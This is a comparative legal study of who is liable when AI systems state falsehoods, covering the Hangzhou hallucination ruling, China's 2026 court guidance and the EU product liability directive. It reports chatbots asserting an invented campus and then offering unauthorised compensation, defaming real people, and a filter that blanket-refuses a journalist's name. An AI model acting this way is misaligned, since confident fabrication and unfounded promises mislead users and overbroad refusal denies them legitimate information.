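# Who is liable when an AI system states something false: Chinese, European and American law compared

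## What counts as a false answer, who is harmed, and which laws apply

Liability for AI hallucinations is the area of law that decides when a company is legally responsible for a false statement by its AI system. Most of these systems are chatbots or the AI-written summaries that search engines place above their links. Both run on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and generate text in reply to a request. People use them to look up court records, drug doses and terms of sale, and some of the answers are wrong. Courts in China, the European Union and the United States have begun to decide who bears the resulting loss, mostly using rules that predate the technology.

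### Hallucination and the errors that resemble it

A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system generates and presents as fact, though researchers use the word less strictly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's request, as when several models miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and extrinsic if it contradicts the training text or the outside world. *Hallucination‐Free* (2025), a test of AI tools for legal research, also counts answers that wrongly cite a source as support. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Paradox in Large Language Models*, argue that focusing on factual error is too narrow because the text's fluency is part of the problem. Magnussen and Böhme (2026), in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*,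 compared three influential definitions and found no consensus. Under one of them, an answer that has merely gone out of date since training is not a hallucination.

These definitions bind no court. For liability it matters more where the falsehood came from and whether anyone meant it.

Disinformation is intentional falsehood. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) distinguishes hallucinations from disinformation because an AI system has no beliefs or intent to deceive, and nobody at the company chose the false sentence. If a person instructs a chatbot to write a smear, however, that person is lying. Because hallucinations involve no intent, rules against lying seldom help their victims, who have to argue that the company was careless or find a rule that imposes liability regardless of carelessness.

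An AI system can also repeat a false source accurately. If a newspaper misreports a trial and a search summary restates the report faithfully, the newspaper made the mistake, and the injured person has someone other than the AI provider to pursue. Magnussen and Böhme similarly hold that a good model preserves the information it receives, so a model that faithfully copies a wrong record does not introduce the error. It can be hard to tell whether the source or the summary introduced an error. Shao gives the example of Google's AI Overview, the summary at the top of its search results, which in February 2025 took an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers from a source and presented it as fact. The story was a joke in the source and became a false statement only in the summary.

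True facts can also combine into a false statement. One answer that Magnussen and Böhme reproduce merges Felix Grundy and Joseph Grundy into a single "Senator Grundy" who served in the United States Senate both in the 1830s and around 1930. Other answers name a real person but get their role wrong. One described Brian Hood, the whistleblower in a bribery scandal at Australia's Reserve Bank, as a convicted criminal, and another described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. Such statements are false and therefore hallucinations, but they differ from outright invention, as when a model described Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had no connection to any murder, as a convicted murderer. When every fact in a merged biography is correct, the error can't be fixed by deleting a bad source, because none of the sources is wrong.

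### Why the errors sound confident, and two ways of declining

Language models make these errors because of how developers train them. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate patterns in a huge body of text. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday can't be worked out that way. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model well fitted to its training text will still get some of these arbitrary facts wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear there exactly once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training removes some of these errors, but tests that give no points for "I don't know" still reward guessing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists another cause, which is that human raters, whose preferences steer the later training, favour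 answers that agree with them. Readers can seldom recognise a guess by its tone. In the experiments of *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), only about 25% of wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 11% of right answers.

A system can also decline to answer. Abstention means declining one question because the system is not confident of the answer. Blanket refusal means declining a whole class of questions, including those the system could answer correctly. Bernklau's case shows how blanket refusal can harm someone. Microsoft's Bing Copilot gave a false account of him, which was not corrected; instead, an output filter stopped the system from using his name at all. Magnussen and Böhme point out that readers and possible employers may then fail to find his journalism, so the filter can harm him again. They would prefer a model that abstains when it is uncertain about a person. They also raise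 the possibility of training a model to decline questions about anyone who is not famous, which would be a blanket refusal because the model could answer some of those questions correctly.

Counting only errors hides how often a system fails to answer. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, so it would score best on such a count. *Hallucination‐Free* avoids this by counting refusals separately, as incomplete answers.

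### Four test cases

The harm a false answer does varies a great deal, and the law varies with it. Four invented cases cover the main kinds.

In the campus case, a student asks a chatbot which campus teaches her degree. It names the wrong city, and she rents a room there and loses the deposit. One company both trained the model and runs the chatbot. A real dispute over a wrong campus address ended in January 2026, when the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's claim, according to Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG.

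In the conviction case, a search summary falsely states that a man was convicted of fraud. A prospective employer reads it and drops his application. The man never used the search engine, so he had no contract with the company, saw no warning and had no chance to check the answer before the employer relied on it.

In the refund case, an online shop runs a chatbot built on another company's system. The chatbot gives a 90-day return period, but the shop's actual limit is 30 days. Relying on that answer, a customer buys a coat and tries to return it after two months, and the shop refuses. Air Canada faced a similar dispute over a discount and argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) cites that episode in arguing for liability as a way to demand accuracy.

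In the dose case, a parent asks a health app how much fever medicine to give a small child. The dose in the answer is several times too high, and the child ends up in hospital. The company behind the app did not train the model.

### Who may be liable, and on what ground

Up to four parties are involved in each answer. The developer trains the model. The provider offers the AI system to the public, whether or not it also trained the model. The deployer uses someone else's system in its own service, as the shop does in the refund case. The user types the request. Users are usually among the victims, but under China's 2026 court guidance on AI disputes, a user who maliciously induces a system to generate harmful content about someone is responsible for the damage. The AI system itself is not a party. Zhao notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the same guidance leaves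 responsibility with the people and companies that develop, provide or use AI.

If the parent in the dose case sues the provider under fault liability, the parent must prove that the provider acted intentionally or failed to take reasonable care. The provider's duty of care consists of the precautions the law expects of a company in its position. Much of the evidence, such as internal tests and earlier complaints, will be in the provider's files. Under presumed fault, the provider must instead prove that it was not at fault. Under strict liability, the provider's care is no defence, but in a product claim the parent must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

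Which ground applies depends partly on whether an AI answer is treated as a product or as information. In Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026), the legal scholar Sun Haoliang explains that the Chinese guidance places self-driving cars under product liability because they are physical products that can injure people directly, whereas generative AI mainly outputs digital information and does not itself cause bodily harm. The dose case is hard to classify this way because the answer harms the child only when a parent acts on it, but the injury is as physical as one caused by a defective product.

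The kind of loss matters as much as the ground of liability. The student in the campus case has suffered pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person, property or reputation. Courts in many countries hesitate to award damages for it outside a contract, because one careless sentence can cost an unlimited number of strangers money. The main tort provision in German law protects life, body, health, freedom, property and similar rights, but not wealth as such. The customer in the refund case has also lost only money, but she can argue that the shop made her a promise and claim under contract law.

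The man in the conviction case can rely on personality rights, the Chinese and German term for rights in one's reputation, name, likeness and privacy. China's Civil Code devotes a whole book to them. American law has no single equivalent and protects reputation through the tort of defamation. Someone who loses a deposit and someone whose reputation is damaged may therefore get different outcomes, even if the same model made the same sort of mistake.

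### The weight of each legal source

In the United States, most such claims arise under state tort law, the rules on compensation for civil wrongs that each state's judges have developed largely case by case. A state supreme court's reading of its own tort law binds that state's lower courts but does not determine the law of any other state. Zhao contrasts this with China, noting that the United States has no nationwide tort standard for AI. Federal law also limits state tort claims. The First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, restricts when a court may award damages for a false statement, even a harmful one. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. How much it protects an AI provider depends on whether text generated by the provider's own system counts as information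 from someone else.

EU regulations, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act, apply directly in every member state. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people rights to rectification and erasure, which is why Magnussen and Böhme treat false statements about individuals as a data protection problem. EU directives set a result that each member state must write into its own law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to do this for the revised Product Liability Directive. Most of the remaining law is national tort law, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have harmonised some of the rules on fault and proof for AI. A German victim of a false summary may therefore have both an EU data protection claim and a German personality rights claim over the same sentence.

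China has no dedicated AI statute. Its courts rely on general laws, above all the Civil Code. Under Article 1165, a person who wrongfully harms another through fault must pay compensation. Regulators also issue administrative measures, which rank below statutes. The most important here are the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Judges use them alongside the Code. In the campus dispute, according to an account on the news site Huxiu, the Hangzhou court used the Measures to classify the app as a service and then applied the Code's fault rule.

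The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, also issues written guidance to judges. Its judicial interpretations are formal rules on how to apply a statute, and lower courts may not issue them. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2026 Supreme People’s Court Work Report, Part II* (2026) counts 15 issued in 2025. For AI disputes, the Court used a less formal type of document on 7 September 2026. The 24 articles in the Supreme People's Court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) are "opinions", a type of policy document. They create no new law, as Zhao explains, but carry considerable practical authority. Article 3 confirms fault liability as the default unless a statute provides for presumed fault or strict liability.

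According to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People’s Congress & the Supreme People’s Court* (2026), the Court's leaders preferred opinions to an interpretation, which has to last and so takes long to draft. The drafters consulted lower courts, companies, scholars and government departments, but not the general public, and left out questions they could not agree on. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) reports that the Court plans to fill these gaps first with reference cases and a question-and-answer platform for judges.

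Many of the early Chinese AI rulings come from three internet courts, in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou. The Hangzhou court opened in 2017 and the other two in 2018. All three hear disputes that arise online, such as those over internet purchases, copyright and defamation, and conduct most of their proceedings online. *AI-related court cases surge in Beijing* (Cao, 2025) reports that the Beijing court had concluded more than 245,000 cases by September 2025 and that the number of AI disputes was growing quickly.

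These courts are prominent, but they are trial courts, and Chinese judgments do not bind other courts as precedents do in the United States. In September 2025 the Beijing court published eight "typical cases" on AI as guidance. National Law Review cautions that such cases may have limited authority unless the Supreme People's Court has itself designated them as typical. It had done so for two of the eight. The outcomes also vary. People's Court Daily mentions the country's first hallucination case, which the provider won, and a case over an invented criminal charge, which the provider lost. Neither side appealed the Hangzhou campus ruling, so no higher court has reviewed its reasoning, and a judge in Beijing or Guangzhou may weigh similar facts differently.

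## Fault: when a Chinese provider has taken reasonable care

The campus case was China's first lawsuit over an AI hallucination. The user asked for less than 10,000 yuan, but the Hangzhou Internet Court set out in some detail the care a provider owes its chatbot's users. The court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment had taken effect, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a commentary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. The dismissal is therefore older than January 2026, the date given by Ivy Liang of Gowling WLG. The full text was still not public when the King & Wood Mallesons lawyers wrote in February 2026, so most discussion of the case relies on the court's summary.

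### An invented campus and an offer of 100,000 yuan

The defendant runs a general-purpose chatbot app on a language model it developed. The plaintiff, whom reports call only Liang, signed up in March 2025 and accepted the user agreement. He was the older brother of a student taking the university entrance exam, according to Hangzhou Daily's *如果生成内容有误,我将赔偿您10万元* (2026). On 29 June he asked the app about applying to a college, and the answer described a campus that does not exist.

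*全国首例生成式AI"幻觉"引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026) reports the rest of the exchange. When Mr Liang told the app that it was wrong, it generated replies repeating that the campus existed, followed by an offer to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information proved false. The replies also suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The app generated an admission of error, again with advice to sue, only after he supplied the college's official admissions information.

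He sued the company for 9,999 yuan. He argued that the false answer had misled him and that the company had to honour the promise of compensation. The company replied that text generated by a model was not a promise by anyone, that it had taken proper care, and that he had lost nothing.

### Why the promise did not bind the company

A promise has legal force in China if it is a declaration of intent, an outward expression of someone's will to create a legal effect. The court held that the app could not make one, because Chinese law reserves that capacity for natural persons, legal persons such as companies, and unincorporated organisations. That left the possibility that the promise counted as the company's own.

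The court rejected that for four reasons. An AI system without legal status cannot be the company's messenger, agent or representative. The company had not used the model as a tool to set or convey a promise of compensation. Neither common understanding nor business practice gave Mr Liang reasonable grounds to rely on a randomly generated offer. There was also no evidence that the company had agreed to be bound by whatever the model generated.

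People do sometimes believe such offers. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* mentions that an AI system offered a security guard 100,000 yuan for his poetry and proposed a signing date, but the deal never materialised. The court's test is whether the belief was reasonable, and much of its reasoning depends on what this company did. In the refund case, by contrast, the shop installed its chatbot to convey its terms to customers. A customer also has more reason to believe in a 90-day return period than in a payment of 100,000 yuan for a wrong address.

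### Why the court treated the chatbot as a service

Because there was no binding promise, Mr Liang had to rely on tort law. The court classified the app as a service, not a product, so strict liability did not apply and he had to show fault under Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code. The court's four reasons for this classification vary in strength.

One reason was that a chatbot has no specific use and that no workable standard exists for inspecting its quality. Judge Xiao, who heads the court's cross-border trade division, adds in a comment on the case that a conventional product has a fixed form, known functions and a known range of risks, whereas a chatbot's answers are never fully reproducible. This reasoning fits a general-purpose chatbot well, but it fits the health app in the dose case less well, because that app has a narrow purpose and a pharmacist could check its doses against a table.

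The court also reasoned that the information a chatbot generates is not usually "highly dangerous" in the Civil Code's sense. But the Code treats highly dangerous activities, such as running a nuclear plant, as a ground of strict liability separate from product liability, so a chatbot outside that category could still be a product.

Another reason was that providers cannot sufficiently foresee or control what their systems generate. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the research office of the Supreme People's Court, made a similar point in September 2026, in CCTV News's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026). He said that answers depend partly on prompts a provider cannot know in advance, and that there are too many answers for the provider to predict, review and block each infringing one.

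Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, takes a different view of control in his article *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* (2026), on liability for damage to reputation. He argues that developers have substantial control over the truth and accuracy of the output because they choose and label the training data, design the algorithms and shape the model, though he accepts that they cannot fully determine any particular answer. The disagreement is partly about whether to look at a single answer or at the model's error rate. The company could not have known that Mr Liang would get an invented campus on 29 June, but it could have measured how often its model invents campuses and decided whether that rate was acceptable.

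The last reason was policy. The court thought strict liability might burden providers unduly and hold back the Chinese AI industry.

### What care the company owed

Mr Liang claimed that the answer had made him miss a chance to apply and that he had spent money checking the facts and pursuing his claim. The court classed all of this as pure economic loss, so he had to show that the company had breached a duty of care. If the answer had injured his reputation or damaged his property, the harm to that right could itself have made the company's conduct wrongful. The man in the conviction case would not need to show such a breach, because his reputation is a protected right, but he would still need to prove fault to get damages.

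The court defined the duty using what Chinese lawyers call dynamic systems theory, in which judges weigh several factors together and a strong showing on one can make up for weakness on another. It chose this approach because the technology is changing quickly and people use chatbots for many purposes. It then set out three duties.

Providers' strictest duty is to screen out toxic, harmful or otherwise illegal content. The duty is less strict for content that is merely inaccurate. According to CTILS, the court found that Chinese law does not require absolute accuracy, and that checking every answer from a general-purpose chatbot would exceed what the technology allows.

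Providers must also tell users, in a notice placed where people will see it, that an AI system generates the content and that it may be wrong. When someone asks a professional question that bears on personal safety or property, the provider must also give a direct warning at the right moment. A parent who asks a general chatbot about a fever medicine would seem to be owed this direct warning.

The third duty is to improve accuracy by using the industry's standard measures, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and bases its answer on them. The court expected these measures to bring reliability up to the market average. It required more for healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship, because lives or mental health may be at stake.

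The court found that the company had taken reasonable care. The company had put notices on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and prominently in the interface. It used retrieval and several layers of safeguards. It had also completed the security filings and assessments that regulators require, which the court counted in its favour. Such filings are better evidence of legal compliance than of accuracy, since they do not show how often a chatbot gives users wrong answers.

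In a comment printed with Song and Wu's report, Cheng distinguishes a duty of result from a duty of conduct. Someone with a duty of result must achieve an outcome, as a carrier must deliver a parcel. Someone with a duty of conduct must make a proper effort, as a doctor must treat a patient competently but need not guarantee a cure. In Cheng's reading, providers owe a duty of result for content that the law expressly forbids, so they are at fault once the system generates it. For accuracy they owe only a duty of conduct, so a false answer does not prove fault.

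The duty of result therefore works much like strict liability, although the court placed it inside a fault rule. The boundary between illegal and merely inaccurate content thus matters, and a false report of a fraud conviction seems to fall on both sides of it, because it is inaccurate and also damages a person's reputation, which the Interim Measures forbid. Cheng's article on reputation suggests the more lenient answer. It treats a provider's statutory duties as duties of conduct, so a provider that has done what the rules prescribe is not in breach merely because a false statement got through.

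Mr Liang would have lost even if the company had been careless, because he offered no evidence of any loss. The court also considered causation under the test of adequate cause, which is broadly whether such an error would ordinarily lead to such a loss. It found that the false answer had played no real part in the decision about where to apply. Mr Liang had caught the mistake during the same conversation.

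The court could have dismissed the claim on that basis alone, so it did not strictly need to set out the three duties. It never had to apply them to a user with a substantial loss. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers consider it an open question what further safeguards a provider would need if a hallucination harmed a user's mental health or led to a death, especially where the user was a child or otherwise vulnerable.

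### Article 3 and the factors for judging fault

Article 3 of the Supreme People's Court's September 2026 Opinions makes fault-based liability the default and sets out what judges should consider when deciding whether someone was at fault.

The Supreme People's Court lists several factors:

- the specific setting in which people use the system, and how autonomously it operates
- how transparent the technology and the information about it are
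- the potential risks and how widely their effects could spread
- the measures that developers and providers took to prevent harm, and what was technically possible
- how well a user who infringes someone's rights with the system could foresee and control the damage.

Elsewhere in the Opinions the Court tells judges to distinguish general-purpose models from specialised ones, and open-source models from closed ones.

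A judge applying this list could reach the Hangzhou result but would not have to. The Court does not rank the factors or explain whether some of them count for or against the provider. For example, a provider might argue that its system was too opaque for anyone to foresee the error, but a judge might hold that opacity against the provider because it left users unable to judge the answer. Article 3 also does not contain the phrase "average market level", and the reference to what was technically possible would allow a judge to expect more than most providers currently do.

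According to Zhao, the Court chose fault-based liability because excessive liability at an early stage could discourage innovation. People's Court Daily reports that members of the Court's adjudication committee, the senior judges who reviewed the draft, also wanted to restrain developers' and providers' drive for profit and make them take more responsibility for safety. The committee held that companies that take the profits must also take the responsibility. Under a separate rule in Article 7, a provider is liable for output that violates personality rights if it fails to act promptly once the victim notifies it.

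### A tool for writing fake reviews

A few months before the campus judgment, another Hangzhou ruling went against the providers, two companies whose writing tool generated product recommendations in the style of a well-known social media platform. The tool was available on the web, as an app and inside WeChat. Users entered a product's name and main features and received a few hundred words that read like a real customer's experience. Membership cost 40 to 168 yuan (Jiang, 2026, *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme*). The platform's operator sued because its business depended on users sharing genuine experiences.

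In February 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court found that the companies had engaged in unfair competition, according to Liu and Zou (2026), in *当“种草笔记”由AI生成，还能信吗*. They appealed, arguing that they supplied neutral technology and that users decided what to generate and how to use it. In August 2025 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court also found against them, holding that they had not taken the reasonable care expected of a generative AI provider. They had to pay the platform 100,000 yuan for its losses and expenses.

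Zhang Zongbin, an assistant judge on the case, explained that a general writing tool follows users' instructions and is not aimed at any particular platform. The companies in this case had named parts of their tool after one platform, advertised text that matched that platform's tone and charged for the service. The court found fault in both how they ran the tool and the purpose it served, according to EHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case*.

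The users in this case knowingly paid for false reviews of products they had not tried, and the claimant was a competitor rather than a misled customer, so the case differs from an ordinary hallucination claim. It still has some bearing on such claims, because the court judged care by the purpose for which the companies had built and sold the tool. A company that markets a chatbot as a medical adviser may find it harder to use the limits of general-purpose AI as a defence.

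The flexible duty of care developed from the Ultraman copyright litigation. According to Hogan Lovells, Hangzhou courts held a platform liable in 2024 for letting users share models that reliably reproduced the Japanese superhero. In the appeal judgment, as Cheng quotes it, the court compared the provider with an ordinary provider in the same industry and considered the state of the technology, the cost of a safer design and the effect of liability on the industry.

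### Does average care reward better accuracy?

A standard based on the average puts pressure on the worst providers, because a company that omits a safeguard its competitors all use risks paying for the resulting losses. But once a company meets the standard, the law gives it little reason to improve further.

Suppose a chatbot is as accurate as its competitors, and its provider could prevent 3 million yuan a year in user losses by spending 1 million on better retrieval. Under strict liability, the provider would save 2 million yuan if every affected user claimed. Under a rule that excuses providers with average accuracy, it already owes nothing, so the improvement would cost it 1 million yuan. It might still improve retrieval to attract customers, but the liability rule gives it no incentive to.

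The average can also stay low, because leaving out an expensive safeguard is normal practice if no provider adopts it. If one provider adopts it and others follow, the average rises, which is what the Hangzhou court had in mind when it described a duty that adjusts over time. But the first company to adopt it gets no legal credit and later has to meet a higher standard.

The Hangzhou court spoke of average reliability, but the evidence it relied on was mostly about the techniques the company used. Two companies can both use retrieval and have very different error rates, because one searches better documents or checks its answers more carefully. A court that asks only whether a company uses retrieval will treat both companies alike.

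Cheng proposes a test that looks more directly at the false statement itself. Under this test, a provider that breaches a statutory duty meant to keep its output accurate is automatically negligent. If it has complied, or no such duty exists, the court asks whether it could have prevented the false statement with the technology available at the time. If the user had not switched on web search, the model answers only from its training, and the court should consider how hard it is to eliminate hallucinations. If web search was on, Cheng compares the provider to someone republishing other people's material, who has to make reasonable checks.

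Under Cheng's test, a provider whose answer is based on a web search has taken reasonable care if it links to a real page supporting the statement, even if the page turns out to be wrong, because nobody can verify the whole internet. The provider is negligent if the link leads nowhere or the answer contains a quotation that appears in no accessible source. The Hangzhou court credited the company with using retrieval, but the court's summary leaves out whether the app searched for anything before answering Mr Liang, or what it found. Those facts could have decided whether the company was at fault under Cheng's test.

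His test also gives providers a reason to check that their links and quotations exist. It does less about a system that finds a real page and misreads it. The link in such an answer works, but the page does not support the statement, and seeing the link may make a user trust the answer more.

### Proving fault inside a closed system

The student in the campus case can prove her loss with a lease and a bank statement. Proving fault is much harder, because the evidence is in the company's files. She would need to know, for instance, what the app searched and whether the company had rejected a better safeguard.

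The provider often supplies some of this evidence itself. The defendant in Mr Liang's case gave the court material on its safeguards, and Ivy Liang advises AI companies to keep records ready for litigation, including incident logs and past versions of their warnings. But a company can choose to submit only the records that help its defence. If the evidence does not settle the facts, the user loses, because Article 1165(1) puts the burden of proof on the user.

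The Supreme People's Court wrote a different rule for copyright disputes. The copyright owner must first show that the AI system generated the disputed work and that it is substantially similar to the original. If the developer denies infringement, it must then produce evidence about where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model operates. In China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026), Judge Li Jian explains that the technology is complex and opaque and that outsiders cannot obtain this evidence. A user who wants to know why a chatbot invented a campus cannot obtain it either, but the Court has not extended the rule to hallucinations.

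In other cases it offers procedural help. Under Article 17, according to People's Court Daily, judges must guide the parties in producing evidence on the disputed facts. Where the facts are specialised, judges should also draw on court-appointed appraisers, the parties' own experts and technical investigators. An expert can explain a retrieval log to a judge only if the court has the log.

Some scholars would shift more of the burden of proof to providers. *AIGC大模型中内源性幻觉难题溯源与版权规制路径*, an article on copyright, proposes that providers should have to prove that they took compliant measures against hallucination. The Ultraman appeal judgment already leans this way, since the passage that Cheng quotes excuses a provider that can prove it took measures matching the technology of the time. For product claims, *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* recommends a presumption of causation, which would help users who lack evidence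 of causation rather than of fault.

### The case for presumed fault

Zhu Xiaofeng, a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, makes a narrower proposal in *The Study on Infringement Liability for AI-Generated Incorrect Personal Information* (2026). Zhu would presume fault when the party responsible for false information about a person is a personal information processor, meaning an organisation that decides how and why to handle people's data. Ordinary fault liability would apply in other cases.

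This fits within Article 3 because a statute already provides the presumption of fault. Under Article 69 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, a processor that harms someone's personal information rights must pay damages unless it proves that it was not at fault. The difficult question is whether a provider whose model invents a conviction for a man is processing his personal information or merely generating text that contains his name. If a court decides that the provider is processing personal information, the man in the conviction case no longer has to prove what happened inside the system. Article 69 does not help the student in the campus case, because the false statement was about a building.

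Zhu would also apply China's rule on objects that fall from apartment blocks, by analogy, to cases in which nobody can tell whether the provider or a user caused the error. Under that rule, if investigators cannot identify who threw the object, the residents who might have done so share in compensating the victim, unless they can show that they did not. The providers and users who might have caused the false statement would likewise compensate the person it harmed. This would give the victim something, but a careful provider might have to pay for a user's malicious prompt. That is in tension with Article 3, under which liability depends on fault unless a statute provides otherwise.

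The Hangzhou court's main objection to heavier liability is that it would discourage innovation. In the comment printed with Song and Wu's report, Judge Xiao warns that strict liability at an early stage could slow or even block the technology's development. The judge thinks a fault rule lets courts develop the standard of care as they decide more cases. The judge also tells the public to treat chatbots as aids for drafting and looking things up, and to verify what they generate. This advice is reasonable for someone choosing a college, but it does not help the man in the conviction case.

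The warning about innovation is a prediction about the effects of strict liability. Presumed fault is milder, because a provider that tested its system and kept its records can still win. The extra cost would come from disclosing those records whenever a claim got far enough, and from paying damages when they were missing. If many users sued over trivial errors, that could be expensive for small companies. Courts could limit the cost by requiring the user to prove the false answer and a real loss before the burden shifted, much as copyright owners must make an initial showing. Mr Liang's claim would still have failed at that point, before the company had to prove anything about its safeguards.

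## Product defect: strict liability for harm caused by wrong advice

Product liability is strict, so the parent in the dose case would not have to prove what the app company tested or ignored. The parent would have to show that the app is a product and that the wrong dose is a defect in it. Both points can be disputed when the harm comes from information a system gave someone.

### The EU's new directive and its start date

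The EU has had strict product liability since 1985. The old directive defined products as movable things, plus electricity, and lawyers never agreed on whether software qualified. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles this by defining software as a product, explicitly including AI systems, whether it runs on the user's phone or on a company's servers. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The rules also cover free chatbots that a company supplies in the course of business.

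People who share open-source software outside any commercial activity are not liable for its defects, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is. An app company therefore can't escape liability by pointing out that it used a free model someone else published.

The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The European Parliament's summary of the act, *Liability for defective products*, states that the new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt the necessary national laws. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Under the directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), an update that substantially modifies a product puts it on the market afresh. A chatbot that a company launched in 2025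 and updates every few weeks could therefore move from the old rules to the new ones, and the parties may well argue about which update caused the change.

Germany's federal cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 for a new Product Liability Act, which would transpose the directive and replace the 1989 Act. Member states may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive on the matters it covers, though they keep some choices, such as how to calculate damages. If a state misses the deadline, a victim there can't sue a company under the directive, because directives bind only states. The court would apply the old national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, and the victim might have a claim against the state for the delay.

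### Which losses count

Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. Strict liability covers death, personal injury, and harm to mental health that is medically recognised and certified and affects the person's general state of health. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses the property exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. A victim who can restore the data from a backup at no cost has no loss to claim for.

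If a chatbot invents a command for freeing disk space, and a user runs it and loses ten years of family photographs, that user has a recognised loss. An accountant who loses a client's files in the same way does not, and neither does the student in the campus case, because the directive excludes pure economic loss. Privacy infringements and discrimination cannot trigger liability by themselves either. Damage to reputation is also not on the list of covered harms, so the man in the conviction case would need another legal basis to claim for his lost job. He might have an argument if the false report caused medically certified depression, since the directive covers psychological injury, but he would still have to show that the summary was a defective product.

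The customer in the refund case lost only the price of a coat, so she gets nothing under these rules. She still has her claim in contract, because the directive does not affect other grounds of liability.

This selection affects which errors providers have reason to fix. Halving the rate of wrong doses may reduce the damages a company pays, but halving the rate of invented campuses saves it nothing under product law, even if invented campuses cost its users more money in total.

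### How a court decides that a product is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. The test concerns what the public may expect, so neither the manufacturer's intentions nor its diligence matters. A court has to take account of all the circumstances, including:

- how the manufacturer presents the product, with its instructions and labels
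- the use that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee
- the product's ability to go on learning after its release
- the safety rules that apply to it
- the needs of the group it is meant for.

The reference to learning is new. *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* (Izquierdo Grau, 2026) treats it as a separate criterion of defectiveness and observes that the directive pays it limited attention. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that nobody at the company taught the system the wrong answer. This rule is less directly relevant to most hallucinations, because a model can invent a dose on the day of its release, before any further learning.

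When a system's answers vary, it is hard to say whether an occasional error makes it defective, for example if a health app gives the right dose 9,999 times and the wrong one once. The public does not accept a car whose brakes fail once in 10,000 stops, but it may accept an encyclopaedia with a mistake on one page in 10,000. The EU Court of Justice considered a related problem in a 2015 case about Boston Scientific pacemakers. The company had found that some of its devices might fail early, and the Court held that a device could be defective because it belonged to a group with an abnormal risk of failure, without proof that the particular device was faulty. By analogy, a claimant might establish a defect by showing that a model gets children's doses wrong abnormally often. The Court stressed how vulnerable pacemaker patients are, so the analogy works best where an error can put someone in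 hospital.

The directive keeps a defence for development risks, under which a manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may exclude it for some products. The defence seems of little use against hallucination claims, because everyone in the industry knows that language models make things up. It does not cover known defects that nobody can yet eliminate. The argument that hallucinations cannot yet be eliminated helped persuade the Hangzhou court, but that court was applying a fault rule.

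### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive adds two kinds of help.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. For a chatbot, the useful evidence would be the conversation log, the documents the system retrieved and the results of tests on similar questions.

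Article 10 then requires a court to presume a defect the claimant can't prove if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of such a malfunction. Once the defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.

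A further presumption applies in complex cases. If a claimant still faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link because of technical or scientific complexity, the claimant need only show that the defect or link is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works or why its workings make proof harder. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

The burden is therefore lighter than the one Mr Liang faced in Hangzhou, even apart from strict liability. Providers also have a reason to keep logs, since a provider without them risks a presumption against it. But the presumptions apply only within the directive, so they do not help a claimant whose loss falls outside Article 6 or whose complaint concerns something the court does not regard as a product.

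### Is a wrong answer a defect or mere content?

Under Recital 13, software is a product regardless of how a company supplies it, but information is not, so product liability should not apply to the content of digital files such as media files and e-books. This is hard to apply to chatbots, because they are software whose output is information.

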